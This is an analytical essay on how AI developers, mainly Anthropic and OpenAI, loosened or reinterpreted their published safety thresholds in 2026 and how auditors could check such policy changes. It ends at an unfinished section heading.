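Holden Karnofsky, who advised on the policy at Anthropic, later said that some staff had believed ASL-3 security was meant to stop even technical employees with authorised access to the weights, while others had understood it to set a lower bar. He thought the higher bar was unrealistic in the time available. His account supports both sides, because the footnote settled a real disagreement inside the company but did so by adopting the easier standard.

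Greenblatt's wider objection was to the timing. Part of the point of publishing a safety policy is that outsiders can criticise it and press for improvements before it matters, and a change made a week before it matters leaves them no time to do so. Greenblatt thought people should count such a change against a company by default, especially when the company doesn't explain the timing, but didn't think it was always wrong. Anthropic explained why it had narrowed the standard but not why it did so that week.

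Honest reassessments tend to come just before a model's release, because that is when a company learns most about its risks. Outsiders can't tell these reassessments from convenient ones. An auditor with access to the files can do better, since version 2.2 required separate written reports on the model's capabilities and safeguards. If Anthropic analyzed the insider threat before there was any sign that it would miss the old standard, the reassessment was probably honest. If the analysis came afterwards, the auditor should report that order of events next to the change.

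### Novel chemical and biological weapons

Anthropic's CB-1 threshold concerns known chemical and biological weapons, and its CB-2 threshold concerns novel ones. Anthropic redefined CB-2 in version 3.3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 26 May 2026, two weeks before it launched Claude Mythos 5. The old wording below comes from *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) and the new wording from version 3.4, whose change log lists no further edit to CB-2.

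| Element | Before 26 May 2026 | From 26 May 2026 | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | "Significantly help" make or obtain and deploy weapons | "Functionally substitute" for scarce human experts | Looser |
| Whom it helps | Threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing | A well-resourced team, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | Unclear |
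| How bad the harm could be | "Far beyond" COVID-19 | "Comparable to or worse than" COVID-19 | Stricter |

Under the new definition, a model reaches the threshold only if the team can use it to design and deploy a weapon from start to finish, when the team would otherwise have had to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists.

Neither text is stricter overall. For example, only the old text covers a hypothetical model that speeds up every stage of a weapons team's work without replacing its best scientist, and that could lead to a pandemic far worse than COVID-19. A model that replaces the scientist, but could lead to nothing worse than a pandemic on the scale of COVID-19, is covered only by the new text.

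Anthropic's critics have focused on the first kind of model. Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *Claude Opus 4.8*, says the new threshold is strictly harder to pass and calls the change another weakening of the policy. "Strictly" is too strong, given the lower bar for harm, but the looser wording on ability probably matters more in practice because a model is likely to help experts well before it can replace them.

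Critics also objected to how Anthropic described the change. In its change log, Anthropic wrote that it had revised the threshold to better track the threat of concern. Two days later, it published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, the report on safety tests that accompanies a new model. According to Mowshowitz and *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, Anthropic called the same change a clarification in that report. It clearly wasn't one, since both imaginary models get a different answer under the new definition.

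The second of these critiques also questions Anthropic's decision not to run new evaluations for Opus 4.8, which the company judged to be no more capable overall than its existing best model. Opus 4.8 did better than that model on two biological tests, including one on evading DNA order screening. The change of wording is a further problem, because the verdict on the earlier model may not carry over. If that model could not significantly help a weapons team, it also could not replace a specialist, and the verdict still holds. But if it fell short only because the possible harm was not far beyond COVID-19, Anthropic would have to reach a new verdict.

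The May 2026 wording may have corrected a drafting accident, the broad phrase about significant help that was in force from February to May. The best evidence is that the new wording is close to the standard in Anthropic's version 2.2, which predates the dispute. That version measured the equivalent threshold by whether a model could raise a team with the skills of new PhD biologists to roughly the level of a world-class, state-backed weapons team. Mowshowitz, however, doubts that a shortage of top specialists is the only obstacle to building such weapons. In a later post on Anthropic's August Risk Report, Mowshowitz (thezvi) accepted that shortage as a reasonable main scenario but still worried about looking at nothing else.

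Anthropic knew a good deal about its next models when it made the change. The contents list of its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5, includes two trials of how much the model helped people with biological tasks and an automated test relevant to CB-2. Anthropic later judged that Mythos 5 did not cross CB-2, but called this a "much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", which is nearly the old definition. An auditor should ask Anthropic whether Mythos 5 would have crossed the old threshold, which depends on how much harm those actors could do with it.

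The change may have made little difference to the protections on Mythos 5. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* points out that Anthropic introduced measures in response to both thresholds, although it considered only CB-1 crossed. The change had a more obvious effect on what the company had to disclose. Anthropic's Risk Reports must discuss whether a model has crossed a threshold and, where relevant, whether the company meets the safety standard it recommends to the industry for such models. For CB-2, that standard probably includes security strong enough to stop most state attackers. A company that judges its model to be below the threshold can avoid that awkward comparison. Anthropic has since applied the new definition to Mythos 5.1 and judged, "with some uncertainty", that this model also fell short of the threshold.

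### When the text stays and the reading moves

A developer can also weaken a rule without editing it, by interpreting it more loosely. This leaves outsiders no redline or change log entry to check.

GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026, was the first model the company rated High for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Brittney Gallagher argues that this rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a group that tracks whether AI companies keep their safety policies. OpenAI wrote in the introduction to its safety report that it was activating the associated safeguards, but acknowledged on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

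In its defence, OpenAI said the framework was ambiguous. The company said it had meant the misalignment safeguards to apply only to models that could also act autonomously over long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown that ability. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, concluded that the wording was not ambiguous. Gallagher does not report that the dispute was resolved, and notes that no independent body exists to settle such disputes before a model is released.

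The case test can compare two readings of a rule as well as two texts. A model with a High cybersecurity rating and no demonstrated long-range autonomy would need the safeguards under the critics' reading but not under OpenAI's. This shows that OpenAI's reading is looser, but not that OpenAI changed its reading. If its staff had used that reading since the framework's last revision in April 2025, OpenAI drafted the rule badly but followed it as intended. If the reading first appeared when the model was nearly ready, OpenAI in effect relaxed the rule. To find out which happened, an auditor would look for internal guidance or earlier decisions that mention autonomy.

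OpenAI's reading also makes the safeguards depend on a finding about long-range autonomy, which the company says it has no robust way to evaluate. For any proposed reading, auditors should ask which models would still trigger the rule. If almost none would, the reading is probably wrong, because few people write a safeguard intending it never to apply.

Gallagher describes looser versions of the same move at other companies. In August 2025, xAI adopted a rule against deploying any model that lies more than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. It then released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%, and argued that the limit did not apply to a coding model. An auditor would want to know where that exception came from, since xAI had published the limit only a week earlier. Google had promised new evaluations whenever an update brought a material gain in performance. In February 2026, it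 released an update to its Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. A spokesperson first said that the existing evaluations covered the update, then that Google had run additional ones.

For disputes like these, auditors could borrow a rule from contract law, under which courts read an ambiguous term against the party that drafted it. The developer chose the words and could have fixed them. The rule would sometimes treat an honest drafting error harshly, so the auditor should report the developer's reading too. It would also help if developers had to write their readings into the next version, where others could compare the texts. In version 2.2, Anthropic promised to aim for this whenever it had to resolve an unintended ambiguity, but version 3.4 contains no such promise.

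### The case for relaxing a promise openly

Anthropic made its largest relaxation in public and defended it at length. Version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy required, at minimum, security against theft by states before Anthropic could train or deploy a model that could dramatically accelerate AI progress. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) changed that requirement to a recommendation for the whole industry and removed the company's commitment to pause without adequate safeguards. GovAI found that Anthropic had lowered none of the protections already in place and had added some duties, such as reporting on models it uses only internally. But the new policy lets Anthropic continue with future models in cases where the old one would have required it to stop.

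Here too, the timing gives reason for suspicion. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating a junior researcher's work, but that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to argue in writing that it had reduced the risks of misalignment to acceptable levels. Version 3.0 removed that threshold. In Anthropic's favour, it published a report on the sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 anyway. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had also been pushing for it since February 2025, long before Opus 4.6 existed, which an auditor could confirm from dated drafts.

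Defenders of the rewrite first argue that the policy was always open to revision, and its text supports this. Version 2.2 set out a procedure for changes, and in a footnote Anthropic reserved the right to lower its required safeguards if a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protections. GovAI traces this escape clause back to version 1.0, which limited it to an extreme emergency. Anthropic broadened it in version 2.0.

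But many readers took the promise as unconditional, with reason. On its first page, version 2.2 describes the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards, while the exception is in a footnote on page 13. Karnofsky concedes that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic had bound itself to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. GovAI adds that the company failed to correct it. The exception also required Anthropic to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own models, and to invest significantly in persuading the US government to act. By rewriting the policy, Anthropic gained the same freedom without first doing either. The current policy has a similar requirement if Anthropic ever relies on rivals' behaviour to justify going ahead while the risk across the industry is high, but Anthropic would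 only have to report on its advocacy.

The next premise is that rivals did not follow. Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses while others continue, the least careful companies set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Gallagher quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, who told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense with competitors "blazing ahead". GovAI counts eleven other companies that adopted similar frameworks, but they did not make it credible that they would pause development. The premise is also partly a forecast, since Anthropic states in the introduction to the rewritten policy that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen".

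The escape clause already covered reckless rivals, so Anthropic could have kept the promise and used the clause if the time came. Karnofsky argues that using it would not have alarmed anyone, because there may be a long period in which a developer can't show that its models are safe but can't convince others that they are dangerous either. Nine months after activating its ASL-3 protections, Anthropic still lacked compelling evidence that the risk they addressed was high. Karnofsky expected that in such conditions other companies would conclude only that they could drop a safety promise as soon as it became inconvenient. That is a fair worry, but some may draw the same conclusion from the rewrite. GovAI fears that other developers will use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return.

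The last claim is that an honest weaker promise is better than one the company will break. According to GovAI, Anthropic could have kept the commitment and paused, kept it and used the escape clause, or dropped it openly and added other measures. GovAI prefers the last option, partly because the escape clause would have tempted the company to understate how much risk it was adding. Karnofsky describes a similar temptation under the old thresholds. There was enormous pressure to find that a model hadn't crossed one, because declaring that it had could have been extremely damaging to Anthropic.

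A sceptic can reply that the company is predicting that it would break its own promise. A commitment can be useful even if the company might not honour it, because breaking it has consequences. GovAI accepts that without the pause commitment Anthropic is more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and that an actual pause would have been a credible warning to others. Anthropic also had a fourth option, which was to keep the promise until a model triggered it and then, if necessary, break it in public. Karnofsky thought a change at the last possible moment would send a worse signal than an early one. The timing makes a large difference to an audit, however, because an early repeal avoids the finding that an open breach would produce.

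If the defenders are right, an auditor should treat the rewrite as a legitimate change, test later conduct against the new text, and focus on whether the Risk Reports are candid, since the new policy relies on them. But if, as they argue, the old thresholds put pressure on Anthropic's judgement, its findings before 24 February 2026 that models fell below those thresholds need closer scrutiny. Karnofsky believes that none of those findings was unreasonable, which an auditor could check against the test results.

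If the critics are right, the auditor still has no breach to report, as with the dropped promise to define ASL-4. But the auditor can keep the old commitment on file and report any later model that reaches the point where version 2.2 would have required a pause. A clean result under the new policy also means less than one under the old policy. Anthropic describes the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap as "not hard commitments", so it can miss one without a breach.

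## Anthropic's automated research threshold, July to November 2026

Anthropic has reworded its threshold for automated AI research twice since it rewrote its safety policy in February 2026. The second rewording took effect on 8 July, one week before the date described in Anthropic's next Risk Report. METR then reviewed the report with access to confidential data and found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by that date. This seems to be the closest any published review has come to testing a developer's verdict against a rule that the developer had just changed.

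### What counts as doubling

The threshold concerns AI systems that can fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams. Anthropic worries about fields such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI, where fast progress could disrupt international security. For now it assesses only AI research, because that is easier to measure and because speeding it up could bring on the other dangers very quickly.

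Since April there have been two ways to cross the threshold. The first is for Anthropic's models to become able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. The second is for AI progress to double in speed, with the automation of research as a plausible cause of much of the doubling. The dispute over July concerns the second.

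Anthropic explains "double the rate of progress" with an example. Suppose that in a normal year the computing power used for new models grows 3-fold and better algorithms make each unit of it 3 times as effective, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9-fold. Two normal years give 9 × 9 = 81-fold, so a developer that doubles its rate of progress gains 81-fold in one year, not 18-fold. Progress at *s* times the normal rate gives a yearly gain of 9 to the power *s*. At 1.5 times the normal rate the gain is 27-fold, and at 1.97 times it is about 76-fold.

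This standard is demanding if AI speeds up only the research. If computing power still grows 3-fold in the year, algorithms have to improve 27-fold for the combined gain to reach 81-fold, and that is normally three years of algorithmic progress. Anthropic accordingly warns that doubling researchers' productivity is not the same as doubling the rate of progress.

The distinction matters because productivity at Anthropic may have doubled well before July without the company reaching the threshold. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), in a note for METR, applied several standard economic models to that figure, and all implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the estimate, which assumes that the new code is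 as good and as concise as the old.

### The three wordings

| Element | Version 3.0 (24 February) | Version 3.1 (2 April) | Version 3.4 (8 July) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceleration | Two years of progress in one | Double the rate of progress | Double the rate of progress |
| Compared with | AI progress in 2018–2024 | The rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI | That rate, and also the fastest extended rate Anthropic has observed without such help |
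| Basis | A model "could" achieve it | Anthropic observes or expects it | Anthropic observes or expects it |
| If the trend continues | Not mentioned | It "could" lead to even greater acceleration | It "seems likely" to lead to even greater acceleration |
| Replacing all research staff | Not a separate route | Crosses the threshold | Crosses the threshold |

A rate is "extended" if it lasted for at least three generations of models. Anthropic's change log lists no edit to this threshold in versions 3.2 and 3.3, so the April wording presumably applied until 7 July.

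The April change replaced a historical baseline, how fast AI improved between 2018 and 2024, with a hypothetical one, how fast Anthropic would be moving today without AI. Anyone with enough data could, in principle, calculate the first, but Anthropic has to estimate the second because nobody can observe it. Version 3.1 did, however, remove the ambiguity between capabilities and productivity. Anthropic described that update as mostly clarification but acknowledged "some substantive changes" to this threshold.

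Under version 3.1, the current rate of progress had to be at least twice the rate expected without AI. Version 3.4, which took effect in July, also requires it to be at least twice the fastest extended rate from before AI helped much.

Anthropic made the change to settle a particular case. Suppose AI capabilities grew 9-fold a year before AI tools mattered and still do, but would now grow only 3-fold a year without the tools. Without them, 9-fold growth would take two years, so progress is twice as fast as it would be without AI, but no faster than before. This case meets version 3.1's test for doubling but fails version 3.4's. Anthropic argues that it shouldn't count, because a steady trend gives reason to expect the same pace to continue, whereas the threshold is meant to catch "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement". In such a process, AI systems speed up the development of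 their successors, which then speed up the development of the next generation.

Running old cases through the new text shows that the change was a relaxation. The threshold in version 3.1 covers every case that the one in version 3.4 does, plus some others. Anthropic can fairly claim that the change was also a correction, because version 3.1 already required a trend that could lead to even greater acceleration, so the purpose was in writing before July. However, the threshold's opening description did not change, and it still covers systems that dramatically accelerate the work of large research teams. AI tools that double what a team would otherwise achieve seem to fit that description, even if the team only keeps up its old pace. Anthropic did name the case it was excluding and explain why, which it had not done for CB-2 in May.

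### A report as of 15 July

Under versions 3.0 and 3.1, a Risk Report had to cover every model that was publicly available when Anthropic published the report. Version 3.4 introduced a coverage date, which can be up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic used all 30 days for the August report, which it published on 14 August with a coverage date of 15 July.

A model that Anthropic released or began using internally on 20 July could therefore be missing from the August report, however capable it was. Anthropic may include newer information but does not guarantee that it is complete. Claude Opus 5 came out after 15 July, so it fell outside the report's required scope. The report did disclose one unreleased system, Model 2, which, according to The Next Web, Anthropic has no plans to release.

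Anthropic must also publish an analysis when it releases a model that is significantly more capable than any whose risks it has publicly analyzed. It must do the same within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. The 30 days start when Anthropic makes that determination, even if its staff began using the model earlier.

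Anthropic wanted thorough reports that would stay useful for several months without last-minute additions. That approach makes sense for most of their contents but fits poorly with a threshold based on the speed of progress. If the pace of progress has doubled, the 30 days before publication contain two months of progress at the normal pace. METR's review appeared 113 days after the coverage date, which would be more than seven months of progress at the normal pace.

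### The figure of 1.97

In the public report, Anthropic described the speedup from AI as significant but less than twofold. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that this compared the pace of work with how fast it would go without AI, and that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code merged into the company's production systems.

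Anthropic was less certain in the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used the private figures to derive an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers than "less than two".

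METR's criticism had merit. The public sentence was true of Anthropic's central estimate, but it did not indicate how close that estimate was to the threshold or that the company thought it might be over. Because Anthropic must now disclose each redaction, an auditor could turn this into a procedural test by comparing the two versions and checking whether a marked redaction accounts for the missing sentence.

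METR concluded only that it was plausible the threshold had been crossed by 15 July. It had more evidence than Jurkovic and colleagues, who had seen only the internal report. Brinsa reports that between 12 August and 29 October, METR could see internal training metrics and the benchmark scores of unreleased models, and could question the researchers who understood them. Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR neither requested nor received direct access to the unreleased models.

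METR had criticised the February report for overlooking substantial acceleration short of full automation. By August, Anthropic was estimating that acceleration, and METR and Anthropic disagreed only about how to describe a number close to two.

### How fast Anthropic was moving by October

On the same day, METR published a broader study of the company's pace, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It draws on the same kind of access but covers October rather than July. Its main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that the research group Epoch AI designed to combine many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025.

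Brinsa reports that, in the main analysis, scores rose about 1.9 times as fast after that month as before it. The confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8, reflects uncertainty about each model's score but not about which models belong in the comparison. When METR tried other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

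METR's overall judgement also drew on evidence that it could not publish. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised this as Anthropic developing AI "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago", omitting the restriction to well-specified tasks and the wide range.

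METR also looked for the cause, because a doubling from extra hardware would not count towards the threshold. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute. It thought that factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but it subjectively estimated that by October 2026 AI accounted for roughly 80 percent of the increase. Anthropic's own staff disagreed about how much of the speedup came from AI. In informal polls, employees said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR gave these answers little weight, and the polls again measured productivity rather than progress.

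The estimate depends heavily on which models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump with Claude Mythos and no lasting change in the rate. Recent internal models make that reading much harder to defend. Adding them raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier system card, to about 1.9.

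Readers can't check most of this. METR reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, with the stated aim of withholding "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It noted that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing all of it might not have ended the argument.

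Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He interprets the thresholds, helps to propose changes to them, and approves each Risk Report together with the chief executive. If an outside reviewer disagrees with him about a threshold, he can therefore propose rewording it.

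### The July evidence under each wording

An auditor should judge the August report by version 3.4, which was already in force, and check it against the earlier wordings to see whether the July change affected the result.

| Version | Question about 15 July | Answer from public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | Could a model fit two years of 2018–2024 progress into one? | Unknown for capabilities; probably yes if "progress" means researchers' productivity |
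| 3.1 | Did Anthropic observe or expect twice the rate it would have had without AI? | Just short on Anthropic's central estimate, but plausibly yes |
| 3.4 | Was the rate also twice the fastest extended rate from before AI helped much? | Unknown; this version can't be easier to cross than 3.1 |

Whether the threshold was crossed under version 3.0 depends on how an auditor reads it. If it measures productivity, Kwa's estimate suggests that it was crossed, but the April footnote ruled out that reading. If it measures capabilities, the auditor needs a measure of progress that goes back to 2018, and METR's comparison starts in March 2024. If AI improved more slowly between 2018 and 2024 than in METR's baseline period, version 3.0's threshold would have been easier to cross than METR's figures imply.

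The change from version 3.1 to version 3.4 matters only if Anthropic had doubled its rate relative to a world without AI but not relative to its own fastest earlier period, or if further acceleration was possible but not likely. On Anthropic's central estimate, its rate had not doubled relative to a world without AI, so it was below the threshold under both versions. If the rate had slightly more than doubled, as Anthropic and METR both thought plausible, Anthropic met version 3.1's main condition, and the comparison with its fastest earlier period could decide the result.

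METR didn't make that comparison when it estimated an acceleration of 1.9. Its baseline was the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025, not the fastest extended stretch within it, and METR warned that a relatively slow spell before late 2025 could make the later increase look larger. If the fastest earlier stretch was 10 percent quicker than METR's baseline, an acceleration of 1.9 would fall to about 1.7, and even a true doubling would fall to about 1.8. But AI tools may already have been helping noticeably by 2025. In that case, the baseline would be faster than progress without AI, and the true acceleration would be higher than 1.9.

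The gap between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with any of these uncertainties. The main benchmark estimate has an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, so a verdict based on a difference of 0.03 makes no sense under any wording of the threshold. How sure Anthropic has to be matters more. Versions 3.1 and 3.4 require the company to "observe or expect" a doubling, but only to find it "plausible" that automation is a substantial cause. "Expect" normally means more likely than not. A central estimate just under two, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low, does not meet that standard, and neither would METR's "plausible". On this reading, Anthropic's August verdict was defensible, though its public description of the evidence was not very informative.

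But "expect" can also refer to the future. A company at 1.97 and still accelerating might well expect to pass two within months, and Anthropic doesn't limit how far ahead the expectation can extend. Mowshowitz quotes METR's list of the material it received, which includes Anthropic's forecasts of a future model's metrics. If Anthropic had such forecasts by mid-July and they implied a doubling, it arguably met the threshold then, whatever its rate at the time. Outsiders can't tell, because neither the forecasts nor their dates are public. An auditor would also want to know when Anthropic first calculated a figure close to two. If it did so before 8 July, it added the second comparison knowing that it might soon meet the first.

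An auditor can use the later internal models to help judge whether the July trend was real, and so whether Anthropic had in fact crossed the threshold. But if those models did not yet exist in August, they can't show that Anthropic's staff were careless then. The threshold's wording blurs the difference between crossing it and judging carelessly, because it is met only "if we determine" that one of the conditions holds. Read literally, this means Anthropic can't cross the threshold without deciding that it has. An auditor should instead ask whether a reasonable company with the same information would have reached the same decision.

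### The November filings

Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026 and again on 2 November. That week, the company stated in its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration, as Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the unredacted version. Cotra concluded from the published findings and the text of version 3.4 that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

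Cotra's conclusion is reasonable for October but does not settle the question for July. It also depends on METR's baseline being roughly the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, which the public evidence neither confirms nor rules out.

In a further filing on 10 November, Anthropic reportedly said that it had met the threshold on the basis of expected progress. Versions 3.1 and 3.4 both allow this, so the company did not need to wait until it had observed a doubling. The determination came less than three months after the August report and five days after METR's review. The August verdict may still have been right, because three months is a long time at this pace. But if expected progress was enough in November, auditors should apply the same test to July and ask what progress Anthropic expected then.

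Crossing the threshold requires Anthropic to stop training or releasing models only in some cases, which depend on what its competitors are doing. For example, if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, it must delay development until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. Otherwise, its main new duty is to complete a full external review whenever a Risk Report covers models past this threshold and omits information that an outside researcher would need to judge the risk. Each section must go to at least one reviewer.

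Crossing the threshold in July could have triggered that duty for the August report. METR's two reviews covered the report's sections on misalignment and automated research, so an auditor would still have to find out whether anyone outside Anthropic had reviewed the section on chemical and biological weapons. In the next Risk Report, due by mid-February 2027, Anthropic will have to compare its safeguards with its recommendations to the industry. For automated research, those recommendations include security against even the best-resourced states, except those in a credible international safety regime.

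## Rules on approving, announcing and justifying a change

Anthropic was free to reword its automated research threshold in July 2026 as long as it followed its own procedure for changing the policy. An auditor can check compliance with that procedure more easily than compliance with most of the policy, because nearly every step should leave a dated record. But the procedure does not limit what the company may change, and the laws that now cover safety policies in California, New York and the European Union add few limits.

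### How Anthropic changes its commitments

Under version 3.4 of the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, and the board approves it in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic must publish the new text on or before the day it takes effect and record the differences from the previous text in its change log.

The clause sets no notice period, so Anthropic can publish a looser rule and rely on it the same day. American federal agencies must normally publish a new substantive rule at least 30 days before it takes effect. A developer may need to move faster to close a gap in its safeguards, but it rarely has an urgent safety reason to loosen a rule. A policy could therefore let stricter rules apply at once and require 30 days' notice for looser ones. That requirement would have kept the old insider standard in force until 13 June 2025,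 three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.

The trust has less power over changes to the policy than over some decisions made under it. It must approve the choice of external reviewers and, together with the board, any Risk Report in which a decision to go ahead depends heavily on comparing Anthropic's models with the risks that other developers' models already pose. But Anthropic only has to consult the trust about a change to the policy, even one that removes one of these approval powers. The company could therefore consult the trust, amend the policy to remove the approval requirement, and then justify a risky release by pointing to its rivals without the trust's agreement. The trust retains some influence through its say in who sits on the board, but an auditor should still look closely at any amendment that affects its powers.

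Anthropic has a softer rule for the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap. The company will "strive to avoid" making goals less ambitious "simply because we are unable to achieve them". This is only a promise to try, and the rule doesn't specify an approver for changes. But it addresses the motive for a change, which the clause on changing the policy does not. Anthropic has made no similar promise about loosening a threshold because it can't meet the associated requirements.

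To test the Roadmap rule, an auditor would compare the date the responsible team first expected to miss a goal with the date the company changed it, then look for any other reason for the change that someone wrote down at the time. The word "simply" in the rule gives the company a lot of discretion, because people can usually find a second reason to drop a goal they are about to miss.

Anthropic also promises to keep past Roadmaps online, but it promises only to keep the current version of the policy and the change log on its website. Outsiders can find older versions, but the company has not committed to keeping them available. Anyone planning a later audit should save a copy of each version when it comes out.

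The Roadmap rule also requires Anthropic to set new goals when it achieves one. The auditor should therefore ask what new goal followed the one that the company removed as complete in October 2026. The next Risk Report must cover changes to the Roadmap and any goals the company missed.

A third rule covers the safeguards that Anthropic describes in its Risk Reports. The company must either follow the description or track and report noteworthy departures, generally in the next report. It can therefore change a safeguard and tell the public up to about six months later. It should also make a "strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase risk. An auditor can compare the safeguards described in one report with those now in place, and check that every noteworthy difference appears in the next report.

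### OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a designee then decides. The board's safety committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse a decision, but changes do not need the board's approval first. An auditor would therefore look for records of the recommendation and the executive decision at OpenAI, whereas the key record at Anthropic is a board vote.

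OpenAI can also lower its safeguards without editing the framework at all. If another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability (the framework's two upper levels) and lacks comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce its own requirements in that area. It set four conditions:

- It must rigorously confirm that the rival's release has happened and has changed the risk.
- It must judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
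- It must publicly acknowledge the adjustment.
- It must keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to support that claim.

Because OpenAI wrote the conditions for this relaxation in advance, it is easier to audit than an open-ended power to amend. The public acknowledgement is simple to check, although OpenAI set no deadline for it. Comparing safeguards is much harder, because OpenAI seldom knows what a rival does internally. The fourth condition also requires little if the rival has almost no safeguards. OpenAI could then stay ahead with very modest ones, and only the second condition would prevent a large reduction.

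The other three developers gave auditors less to check. In February 2025, Google DeepMind said it would review its Frontier Safety Framework periodically and expected it to evolve substantially. Meta said that month that it would update its Frontier AI Framework. Neither document appears to name a body that must approve revisions or to promise a log of changes.

A developer can break a commitment to change its policy, just as it can break any other commitment. In its February 2025 draft, xAI promised a revised policy within three months. It missed the May deadline and published the revision in August. This promise was unusually easy to audit because it had a date and a single deliverable.

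### Turning the clauses into audit tests

Anthropic's clause has enough steps to yield four tests.

| Step | Evidence to request | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Board approval | Dated minutes or written consent, with the exact text attached | The board voted after the effective date, or approved a different draft |
| Consultation with the trust | The draft sent to the trust, the date, and any reply | The trust received the draft after the vote |
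| Publication | Server records and an independent web archive's copy | The text appeared after the effective date |
| Change log | A redline that the auditor makes from the two full texts | The log omits an edit that changes the result of a realistic case |

The consultation test is the weakest because the clause does not define consultation. An email sent to the trustees an hour before the vote might satisfy the clause. An auditor can make the test more informative by recording how long the trust had to respond, whether it objected, and whether the board saw any objection before voting. A very short response time may not be a breach, but readers would want to know about it.

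The approval date also matters for judging what the company knew. Anthropic must publish a change by its effective date, but it does not have to publish it promptly after the board approves it. If the board had approved the July 2026 wording in early June, staff could have spent a month preparing the August Risk Report with a looser threshold in mind while outsiders still read the stricter one. This would break no rule, and nobody outside the company could see it without knowing the approval date.

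The redline takes the most work. The auditor should make it independently, because a marked-up copy from the company may compare the wrong drafts. For each edit, the auditor then checks whether the log mentions it and whether a reader of the log could tell which way the rule moved. The 2026 entries vary in how clearly they show this. In July, Anthropic clearly recorded that it now had to share unredacted Risk Reports with fewer employees. In May, it did not indicate that the new threshold for novel biological weapons was looser on ability and stricter on harm. In the same entry, it said it had refined its approach to updates between Risk Reports, without saying in which direction.

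Some edits are harder to find in the log. In July, Anthropic explained its main change to the automated research threshold at length, but did not separately mention that further acceleration now had to seem "likely" and not just possible. Version 3.0 made the largest change but has the shortest entry, a single sentence and a link to a summary elsewhere. A complete rewrite is difficult to log line by line, but readers also need the most help with one, and they can easily miss a dropped promise, as the dispute over ASL-4 showed.

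Auditors should also make a redline comparing the first version in the audit period with the last. The log compares each version only with the one before it, so several small edits to the same clause can add up to a large change that doesn't appear in any single entry. For calendar year 2026, the auditor would compare version 2.2 with version 3.4 as well as working through the five revisions in between.

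Staff may notice a problem before the auditor does. Anthropic's staff can anonymously report possible non-compliance with the policy, and the company must update the board on these reports every quarter, whether or not it substantiates them. An auditor can ask for any reports that concern a policy change.

### When the board approves a relaxation correctly

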